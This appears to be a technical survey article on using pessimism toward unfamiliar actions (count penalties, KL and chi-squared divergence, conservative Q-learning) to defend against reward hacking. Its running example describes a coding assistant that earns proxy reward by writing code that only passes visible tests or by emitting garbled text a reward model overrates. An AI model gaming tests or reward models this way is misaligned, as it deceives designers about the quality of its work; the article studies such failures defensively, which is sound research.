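# Pessimism toward unfamiliar actions as a defence against reward hacking

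## Reward hacking and the idea of penalizing unfamiliar actions

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's training score by exploiting errors in that score, without producing more of what the designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Designers can seldom specify or measure everything they care about, so they train the system on an approximate measure of it. A system that optimizes this measure hard enough tends to find actions that score well without serving the designers' goals.

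One family of defences steers the system away from actions unlike those in its data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces a method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from a fixed log of past behaviour. Quantilizers choose at random among the better actions of a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best. Developers who train language models from human feedback usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and some also subtract a measure of the reward model's uncertainty from its score. These methods come from different literatures but rest on much the same reasoning, that a very high score on a strange action is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. The general name for this approach is pessimism, which means choosing actions by a low estimate of their value, and a lower one where there is less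 evidence.

### Basic terms and a running example

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation can be a prompt and the action a whole answer. A policy's value is the total reward expected from following it from a given starting point, which is the textbook definition used in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). A chess program's policy gives the probability of each move, and its value in a position is the average result it gets from there.

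The true reward is what the designers want, and they usually cannot measure it during training. For a coding assistant, it might be whether the code works in every case the user will meet. The proxy reward is the score used in training, such as the share of visible tests that the code passes. Often a reward model supplies this score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and a network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The paper adds that automatic checks such as unit tests are reputed to resist hacking because they are objective, but that they are narrow because they measure only the outcome they can verify, not how the system reached it.

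Suppose a coding assistant can respond to a bug report in four ways.

| Response | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fix | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Careful fix | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Code written only to pass the visible tests | 0.0499 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Garbled text that the reward model scores very highly | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0 |

The base probability is how often the base policy, here the assistant before reinforcement learning, gives each response. The base policy's expected true reward is 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.645, and its expected proxy reward is 0.670, so a designer who checked only the averages would think the proxy was fairly good. A system that maximizes the proxy picks the garbled text every time and gets a true reward of zero.

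Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in what they compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The coding assistant meets the second condition, since it earns a true reward of 0 against the base policy's 0.645. It does not meet the first. Over the base policy's own responses the correlation is about −0.01, because the test-only code, at one response in twenty, cancels the agreement between the two scores on the honest fixes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) instead looks at changes during training. Its warning sign is overoptimization, the stage at which proxy reward rises while true reward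 falls. The paper does not offer this as a full definition, since an exploit can be present from the beginning, or can raise the proxy without changing quality.

Overoptimization does not need training at all. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger N means stronger optimization. For the coding assistant, the expected true reward under best-of-N works out as

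$$0.9 \times 0.95^N - 0.3 \times 0.7^N.$$

This is 0.645 at N = 1, peaks at 0.669 at N = 3, and falls to 0.530 by N = 10. At N = 10, the assistant returns test-only code 40 percent of the time and garbled text 0.1 percent of the time. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar rise and fall with a small Llama model answering school mathematics problems. Accuracy reached 79.3 percent at the best N and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512.

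KL divergence measures how far one policy π has moved from another, β:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and identical policies have a divergence of zero. An assistant that always gave the careful fix would have a divergence of ln(1/0.25) = 1.39 nats from the base policy. The divergence would be 3.00 nats if it always wrote test-only code and 9.21 nats if it always wrote garbled text.

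### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Picking the option with the highest estimate favours options whose estimates err upward. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. In the simplest case, N judges estimate the quality of one item with the same bias, so their judgments differ only by random noise. The highest judgment is always the one with the largest error, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out. On average, it exceeds the typical judgment by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This multiplier is 0.85 for three judges, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

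In best-of-N, a single scorer ranks many answers, so a high score reflects both quality and noise. How much it reflects each depends on the score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from true quality. If quality and noise are normally distributed and reliability is one half, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is noise.

Overestimates also do more damage than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that makes the asymmetry exact. Let f be the true objective and f̂ the proxy, let x* be the truly best choice and x̂* the choice with the highest proxy. Then

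$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}^*) \;\le\; \inf_x \big(f(x^*) - \hat{f}(x)\big) + \sup_x \big(\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\big).$$

The left side is the loss from trusting the proxy. The infimum is small as long as one reasonable option is not seriously underestimated, but the supremum is small only if no option is much overestimated. For the coding assistant, the terms are 0.9 − 3.0 = −2.1 and 3.0, which add up to 0.9, exactly the loss from choosing the garbled text over the careful fix. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reaches a compatible view by classifying reward errors by their effect on training. The errors that can lead to hacking are those that give a bad output a higher score than the best one. A bad output with a middling score can merely slow learning, by holding the policy near it for a while.

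Large overestimates are most common for actions with little data. Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first gives a reward of 1 with 99 percent probability, and the data include 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others does so with 1 percent probability and has been tried once. About ten of those 999 will have a perfect record, while the good action will almost certainly have a few failures. Choosing the action with the highest average therefore picks a bad one nearly every time. Choosing by a lower confidence bound picks the good action instead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this sort, subtracts about 0.015 from the average of the well-tested action at 99 percent confidence and about 1.5 from that of an action with a single trial.

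Neural networks add another difficulty because they produce a confident number for any input. Training reduces error only on inputs like those in the data and, as Levine and colleagues note, does not guarantee accuracy on other inputs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) describes an experiment in which a standard algorithm was trained to control a simulated running robot from a fixed set of expert recordings. Its value estimates became enormous while the robot's actual returns were negative, and adding samples did not close the gap.

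### Two assumptions behind the methods

Penalizing unfamiliar actions helps against reward hacking only if large reward errors occur mostly on unfamiliar actions and the method can identify those actions.

The claim about where errors lie has decent support. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimization moves a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely cover, where superficial features such as length or a confident tone dominate the score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They distinguish it from regressional Goodhart, the ordinary optimizer's curse, which occurs even well inside the normal range. The extremal form worries them more because weak optimization may not reveal it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind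 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, report a related intuition that finding a reward hack takes more optimization pressure than finding the desired behaviour. They still doubt that just optimizing less is worth the loss in performance.

Not all the evidence supports the assumption that exploits are unfamiliar. In some of the experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), best-of-N lowered the true reward even at small N. A few draws mostly yield typical answers, so the scorer in those cases was probably misranking common ones. The test-only code is a similar case, because the base policy already produces it in about one in twenty responses. The assumption does not hold for exploits that the base policy produces with appreciable probability.

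Yu and colleagues state that a usable measure of unfamiliarity must be small on typical answers and large on atypical ones, so that the corrected score seldom exceeds the true reward yet stays close to it for good answers. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't help because the ranking stays the same. Buckman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of varying penalty. Uncertainty-aware methods estimate how wrong each value could be and subtract that amount. Proximal methods penalize any departure from the behaviour in the data, which the paper shows to be the same idea with a very crude estimate of uncertainty. Because the estimate is so crude, a proximal method may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data.

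*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking by the gap between proxy and true reward, and aims to weaken learning wherever that gap is likely to be large. Nobody can observe the gap during training, so the method uses uncertainty as a substitute, and it works to the extent that the two are correlated.

### Three things "familiar" can refer to

Much of the disagreement over these methods concerns what counts as a familiar action. The action might resemble the reward model's training data, in which case its score is more likely to be accurate. It might be something the base policy often does, which is what KL divergence measures. Or it might be behaviour that people know to be safe and want to preserve.

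Researchers often use one kind of unfamiliarity as a proxy for another. Yu and colleagues want to detect answers unlike the reward model's training data, but for convenience they build their detector from answers sampled from the base model. That seems reasonable when the reward model was trained on similar answers. It seems less reasonable when a developer borrows a reward model trained on another system's output, because an answer can then be typical of the assistant but unfamiliar to the reward model.

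*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the gap between the base policy and safe behaviour more sharply. A base policy is usually an imitation of people whom the designers trust, and a policy with a small KL divergence from the imitation can still have a large one from those people. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitation, being uncertain, gives it a probability of 0.005. The trusted policy's divergence from the imitation is then only about 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the trusted people, because it sometimes does what they never do. For quantilizers, Demski and Garrabrant ask where anyone would get the trusted distribution that the guarantee requires, one whose average error is below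 a known limit.

The test-only code fits some of these meanings but not others. It is familiar to the base policy, and quite possibly to the reward model if annotators saw such code and approved it, but no one has found it to be safe. A sound fix in a rare programming language could be good practice yet almost absent from both the assistant's output and the reward model's data.

### Errors that more data cures, and errors that it does not

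Some reward errors are statistical, meaning that they come from having too little data and shrink as relevant data accumulate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* illustrates this with reward experiments in which hacking was more apparent when the reward model had less training data and more pronounced when its labels were noisy. Hacking could also appear without label noise.

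Systematic errors persist however much data is collected, because the data or the model is wrong in a consistent direction. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that selection can favour policies that look good because of these errors, as well as those that look good because of random noise. For example, a model too simple to express the truth remains biased even with infinite data, and a policy chosen for its predicted results can benefit from that bias. The usual remedy for the winner's curse, choosing a policy with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other, addresses only random noise. In the paper's simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard evaluation method reported employment gains of around 60 percent, and the figure was stable when the data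 were resampled. An accurate and well-calibrated model offered no protection, because its accuracy had been measured on past assignments and the new policy made different ones.

The coding assistant example has one error of each kind. Garbled text scores 3.0 because the reward model has hardly seen any, and a few labelled examples would lower the score. Until then, the text's rarity is a good sign that its score may be wrong, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions is well suited to catching it. The test-only code scores 1.0 because its raters see that the tests pass. A thousand more ratings made the same way would give the same score with a narrower margin of error, so a penalty based on uncertainty would shrink. If the designers rule out garbled text, a system that maximizes the proxy switches to the test-only code and still earns zero true reward.

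## Value pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past behaviour, without letting it try anything new. Each entry in the log records a situation, the action that followed, the reward and the next situation. The approach suits fields such as medicine and autonomous driving, where records are plentiful and trial and error can hurt people. Researchers have worked out the theory of pessimism most fully for this setting, including the conditions under which penalising unfamiliar actions is sure to help.

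### How errors grow in a fixed log

Most methods estimate a Q-value for each action in each state ("state" is the field's word for a situation). The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, the standard algorithm, repeatedly moves each estimate toward a target built from the log:

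$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log, but a′ is chosen by taking the maximum over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. If the network overestimates the value of one of those actions and the maximum selects it, the error enters the estimate for s. Later updates carry the error to the states before s. If every update adds an error of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the errors build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, a hundred times the error from a single update.

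Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. The log may contain nothing close to the action in question. It may contain too few examples to show accurately what usually follows. Training also favours accuracy on actions common in the log, which may not be the ones the new policy selects.

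Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot. In one, a second agent learned from the same data as the agent collecting it, at the same time and with the same algorithm, but did much worse in every trial. In another, the agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert, yet soon moved to actions the expert never took. An online agent that overrates an action will try it, receive a low reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't do this because it learns only from logged data.

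In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how far policies drift from logged behaviour when trained to raise estimated value. They defined a region meant to contain 95 percent of the actions of a policy that only imitates the log, and 6.8 percent of that policy's actions fell outside it. For two policies that started from the same point but were trained to raise estimated value, the shares were 16.8 and 31.3 percent. The value estimates tended to be higher for actions outside the region.

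### Value iteration with a count-based penalty

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty that depends on how often an action appears in the log. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse this for a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1. Their method scores each action by its average logged reward minus

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

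where N(a) is the action's count, |A| is the number of actions and δ is the acceptable chance of error. Four times as much data halves the penalty. An action missing from the log gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. Without a penalty, even a very good log can mislead. The paper proves that for any log of at least 500 samples there is a problem in which the best action makes up more than 90 percent of the log, yet choosing the highest average loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward.

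Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to tasks of H steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the end:

1. Set the value of every state after the final step to zero.
2. At step h, estimate from the log the reward for each action plus the value of the state it leads to.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ, and clip the result to between 0 and the most reward that the remaining steps could give.
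4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, record that result as the state's value, and move to step h − 1.

The penalty Γ has to be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate in step 2 is wrong by more than Γ. For a finite table of states and actions, Jin and colleagues use Γ = k/√(n + 1). Here n counts how often the log contains that action in that state at that step, and k grows with the size of the problem and the number of steps.

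When values are computed backward from later steps, a penalty on a later action also lowers the value of the earlier actions that lead to it. In a two-step task, for example, the first action might earn nothing and lead to either state X or state Y. The log has 10,000 examples of each first action. It has 400 examples of the best action in X, with an average reward of 0.8, and four of the best action in Y, with an average of 1.0. If the penalty is 1/√n for an action with n examples, X is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 and Y is worth 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. After the first step's own penalty of 0.01, going to X scores 0.74 and going to Y scores 0.49. The agent therefore avoids going to Y, even though that action is well tested, because the log has little data on what comes next.

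Online algorithms often do the opposite, adding a similar term to uncertain estimates to encourage the agent to explore. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as this logic inverted. The drawback of pessimism is that the agent avoids poorly covered actions even when they are good. Penalties that depend on the count alone also tend to be larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls a penalty of order H/√n overly pessimistic and favours one that also uses the estimated variance, so that an action with steady results is penalised less than an erratic one with the same count.

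### What the log has to cover

The guarantee behind these methods has a short proof when there is only one choice to make. Suppose each estimate r̂(a) lies within Γ(a) of the true average r(a), and let â be the action with the highest penalized score. Then for any other action a,

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - \Gamma(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2\,\Gamma(a).$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one uses the fact that â had the highest score. The loss from choosing â instead of a is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about a. Uncertainty about the other actions doesn't affect this bound, however many there are and however badly the log represents them. For problems with H steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the optimal policy would incur along its path.

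Rashidinejad and colleagues express the result in terms of coverage. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of the time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let d^D(s, a) be the share of the log that shows the same thing. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is the smallest number C^π for which

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

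A small coefficient means that the log covers everything π does. For a single choice, the coefficient of a policy that always takes action a is 1 divided by a's share of the log. If the coding assistant's base policy produced the log, the coefficient is 1.4 for the ordinary fix, 4 for the careful fix, 20 for the test-only code and 10,000 for the garbled text. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss relative to π is at most √(C^π/N) for a log of N samples. With 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.02 for the careful fix and 1 for the garbled text. The bound for the garbled text is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

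So the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well. Much of the earlier theory assumed that the log covered every policy, which real logs seldom do. The learned policy can also be far better than whoever produced the log. Jin and colleagues point out that many poor actions in the log do no harm as long as it also contains enough good ones.

The method is nearly optimal when the best action makes up at most half of the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that copying the most common action works better when the best action makes up more than half, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the log grows. With a very large penalty, the method simply copies the most common action.

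### Correct rewards as a premise

Jin and colleagues assume very little about the log. Its actions can come from any policy, including one that does not explore, or even from an adversary. Their only condition, which they call compliance, is that the logged rewards and next states come from the actual task, so an adversary cannot alter them.

A log labelled with a proxy reward violates this condition if the true reward is what matters. Let e(a) be the proxy's error, meaning its average for action a minus the true average. The same three-step argument then gives

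$$r(a) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; 2\,\Gamma(a) + e(\hat a) - e(a).$$

More data shrinks Γ(a) but does not change e(â), the error on the chosen action. Pessimistic agents sometimes behave well under wrong rewards, but this guarantee does not explain why.

In the coding assistant example, suppose the log contains the base policy's responses in their usual proportions, each with its proxy reward, and a response that appears n times receives a penalty of c/√n.

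| Response | Count in 10,000 | Score, c = 3 | Score, c = 10 | Count in 1,000,000 | Score, c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fix | 7,000 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 700,000 | 0.59 |
| Careful fix | 2,500 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 250,000 | 0.78 |
| Test-only code | 499 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 49,900 | 0.96 |
| Garbled text | 1 | 0 | −7 | 100 | 2.0 |

With 10,000 samples and c = 3, the penalty rules out the garbled text, but the test-only code ranks first. Raising c to 10 puts the careful fix first. With a million samples and the same c, the garbled text ranks first by a wide margin, because the dataset now contains a hundred garbled samples that all score 3.0. That is good evidence that garbled text scores 3.0, so the penalty becomes too small to rule it out.

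In the smaller log, the careful fix wins for any c between about 8.1 and 24.9. Above that range, the ordinary fix wins because it is the most common response. In the larger log, the range is 81 to 249. To keep the same outcome, c would have to grow with the square root of the sample size so that the penalty never shrank, which no theory of sampling error would justify. Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula, adapted to rewards between 0 and 3 and with their suggested δ of 1/N, gives a c of 7.1 for the smaller log and 8.5 for the larger one. These values select the test-only code in the smaller log and the garbled text in the larger one.

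### Conservative Q-learning

Counting works poorly for a robot with a camera or a language model, which rarely meets exactly the same state twice. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* avoids counts by adding two terms to the loss that trains the Q-values:

$$L(Q) = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

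The last term is ordinary Q-value training, where y is the target computed from the logged reward and the next state. The first term lowers the Q-values of actions sampled from a distribution μ, and the second raises those of actions in the log D. The two cancel where μ matches the distribution of actions in the log. The method normally sets μ to the policy it is training or something close to it, so the penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the log. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

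For a finite table, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact solution. Write β(a|s) for the share of the log's actions in state s that are a. The part of the loss that involves Q(s, a), for one state, is α(μ − β)Q + ½β(Q − y)². Its derivative is zero when

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

If μ chooses an action twice as often as it appears in the log, the action's value falls by α. If μ chooses it ten times as often, the value falls by 9α, and if μ never chooses it, the value rises by α. If μ chooses an action that never appears in the log, that action's value in the table can fall without limit.

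The reduction in the policy's overall value follows directly. Set μ equal to the policy π and average over the actions that π takes. In a single state, the value falls by

$$\alpha\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right) = \alpha\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right) = \alpha\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\beta(a|s)}.$$

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) note in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the last sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence of the policy from the logged behaviour. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Over many steps the reductions add up, with the usual discounting, along the states the policy visits, so the policy's estimated value is below its true value if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. This guarantee covers only the average over the policy's actions,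 and individual actions that are common in the log can still be overestimated. Dropping the term that raises the estimates of logged actions would put every estimate below the true value, but would make the underestimation much larger.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence as the chosen action becomes rarer under the base policy. A policy that always gives the careful fix has a chi-squared divergence of 3 from the base policy, compared with 19 for one that always writes test-only code and 9,999 for one that always writes garbled text. KL divergence rises only from 1.39 to 9.21 across the same three policies. This faster growth has also led to interest in chi-squared penalties for language models.

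A divergence penalty does much less against an exploit that the base policy already uses. The policy that maximizes proxy reward minus α times the divergence usually mixes different responses. With α = 0.02, the coding assistant would give the careful fix 62 percent of the time, test-only code 37 percent and garbled text 0.6 percent. Its true reward would be 0.56, below the base policy's 0.645. With α = 0.1, it would write test-only code 13 percent of the time and its true reward would be 0.644. In this example, no α raises the true reward above the base policy's, because the proxy and true rewards are very slightly negatively correlated over the base policy's responses.

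Unlike a count-based penalty, the chi-squared reduction depends on proportions, so a larger log with the same proportions leaves it unchanged if α stays fixed. This makes it the safer of the two when the reward is wrong. However, the paper's proofs require α to be only large enough to cover sampling error, so with unlimited data an extremely small α is enough. A designer who lowered α for this reason would have the same problem as in the million-sample log.

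In practice the method rarely computes any of these ratios. The best-known version lets μ favour whatever actions currently have high Q-values, with a bonus for spreading its choices. For a finite set of actions, this turns the first term of the loss into

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\ln\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)\Big],$$

a smooth stand-in for the highest Q-value in the state. The authors report that it takes about 20 extra lines of code on top of a standard algorithm. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practitioners either fix α, often between 1 and 10, or let the program adjust it during training.

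### The original benchmark results

The 2020 paper tested conservative Q-learning mainly on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores are normalized so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The comparisons included behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged behaviour, and several methods that keep the policy close to it. The gains were uneven, as this selection shows.

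| Task and log | Behaviour cloning | Best earlier method that stays close to the log | Conservative Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking robot, random and expert data mixed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Walking robot, data from one mediocre policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopping robot, mediocre and expert data mixed | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
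| Robotic hand turning a pen, partly cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

The method did best on logs that mixed good and bad behaviour, where it could pick out the good parts, as the coverage theory would predict. It roughly matched earlier methods on logs from a single policy, and plain imitation beat it on the pen task.

The paper also used logs from an agent that had learned to play Atari games. With 1 percent of the log, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the best alternative. With 10 percent, it scored lower than earlier methods on two of the five games. On three robot tasks, its value estimates were below the returns the policies earned, while the alternatives tended to overestimate.

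In all these experiments, the benchmark's rewards count as correct. The results are evidence that pessimism controls extrapolation error, but they don't test whether it prevents reward hacking.

### Conservative methods in 2025 and 2026

Later work found that the same caution can hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots and raised the random share from 50 to 90 percent. Conservative Q-learning did worse as the share rose, although every log held a million samples, at least 100,000 of them from an expert. When good actions are a small minority of the log, a policy that always takes them has a large chi-squared divergence from it.

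Published comparisons between methods are also less certain than they appear. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers often tuned their methods by running them in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid, and did not report how much they did so. Many also copied baseline scores from earlier publications, as the 2020 paper did for its locomotion tasks. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no method is strong on every dataset.

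Pessimism needs careful tuning because the right strength is hard to guess. Lin and colleagues varied α on a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. The policy stayed closest to the logged behaviour at α = 2 but succeeded most often at α = 10. Still larger values reduced success without keeping the policy any closer to the log. They suggest that an excessive penalty flattens all the Q-values, so the agent can no longer tell good actions from bad ones. They found the best setting by measuring success, which designers cannot do when their only measure is a flawed proxy. Tuning the coding assistant's α for the highest proxy reward would lead designers to choose the smallest value available.

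*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) describes conservative Q-learning as one of the most widely adopted baselines in the field and proves a performance guarantee for one form of it. Researchers have also applied the method outside laboratory benchmarks, such as to tuning mobile phone networks in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025).

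Later methods based on it mostly try to keep the protection while underestimating values less. Calibrated Q-learning, as *SMAC* (2026) explains, changes the penalty by using the returns observed from the logged states. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents another such method and reports results that match or exceed the strongest alternatives on several kinds of log from simulated robots.

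Other recent work gets good results with no pessimism in the value estimates. Lin and colleagues train one network to imitate the log and another to estimate values, and never let the second influence the first. At each step the imitator proposes several actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value, which is best-of-N sampling applied to every move. With one popular method for estimating values, this change raised the average success rate on 30 tasks from 48 to 68 percent, and even plain Q-learning worked well as the value estimator. The imitator still restrains the agent, since it rarely proposes unfamiliar actions. But it would propose an exploit that is common in the log, and the agent would take it because its estimated value would be the highest.

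*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns a set of possible models of the environment, all of which fit the log. The agent trains to do well on average across these models and adapts to what it observes after deployment. On 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it set new records on seven. It was most useful when the log was of low quality.

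A simple example from the same paper shows why. An agent can choose between two slot machines, and the log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second is much better. Ni and colleagues' agent briefly tries the second machine and stays with whichever pays more, losing little if the second is worse. This works because the payouts it observes are what it is meant to maximise. If the coding assistant could explore the same way while receiving the proxy reward, it would try the garbled text, observe a score of 3.0 and keep producing it.

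## Why pessimistic agents can behave well under wrong rewards

The proofs for pessimistic methods assume that the rewards in the log are correct, but in practice some agents learn good behaviour even when the rewards are useless or backward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents to study this. In many of the runs, they replaced every reward in the log with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its own negative. One group of agents controlling a simulated one-legged robot hopped for almost the full 1,000 steps of an episode, even though the negated reward penalised them for every step they stayed upright.

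Nobody designed pessimism to suppress reward errors, which makes this result the strongest evidence that it can. The size of the effect depends mainly on what is missing from the log.

### Maximizing a reward without leaving the data

Because a penalty on a later action also lowers the value of earlier ones, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids even a common action if the log has nothing on what to do afterwards. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They show that the agent in effect solves a constrained problem:

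$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0, \qquad c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu(s,a) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here r̃ is the reward in the log, whether right or wrong, and μ is the distribution from which the log comes. V is the expected discounted total of the quantity in its subscript. Since c is never negative, the constraint holds only if the policy never reaches anything outside the data. Plain imitation can break this constraint because some of the actions that the log contains for the current state may lead to states where the log has no further data.

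The proof covers every reward function that matches r̃ on the data and takes any value between −R and 1 elsewhere. An algorithm is pessimistic enough if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every one of these functions. One of them is r̃ minus a large penalty for leaving the data, and a policy that is nearly optimal under that function can rarely leave the data. A larger R allows a larger penalty and so a stricter constraint. Li and colleagues prove that several algorithms meet this condition, including Rashidinejad and colleagues' count-based method, but they don't prove it for conservative Q-learning.

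### A grid world with lava

The paper's simplest example is a five-by-five grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other move. The log holds 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out. In the other 400, it walks into the lava and the recording stops.

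Imitation copies the most common route, ends up in the lava and scores −1.19. A version of Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and scores 0.92, the best possible result, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

This works because the log contains no action for the state after the agent touches lava. The algorithm therefore gives that state a floor value, which Li and colleagues set below the worst possible return. With all rewards at zero and no count penalty, the floor is −1, so the route into the lava has a value of −1, compared with 0 for the route to the key.

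The choice of floor is essential. Jin and colleagues' original algorithm sets the floor at zero, so with zero rewards it would value every route at zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the key.

### When staying within the data is enough

Avoiding the unknown helps only if the known options are good. Li and colleagues call a data distribution positively biased when every policy that approximately solves the constrained problem also does well on the true reward r. More exactly, μ is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if

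$$V^{\pi^*}_{r} - V^{\pi}_{r} \;\le\; \varepsilon + O(\delta)$$

for every r̃ in the set and every policy π that comes within δ of solving the constrained problem for r̃. The policy π* is the best one for the true reward. A small ε means that even a badly wrong reward from the set does little damage.

The main theorem combines this definition with the survival instinct. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough, its policy loses at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more pessimism and more data. The policy's chance of leaving the data shrinks in the same way.

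Data from an optimal policy have this bias whatever the reward, because an agent can stay within the data only by following that policy. The lava example has length bias, the paper's term for data in which longer recordings tend to show better behaviour. Length bias is common where someone stops a failing robot, or where an episode ends when the robot falls. The policy that produced the data can be poor, as it was in 400 of the 500 grid-world episodes.

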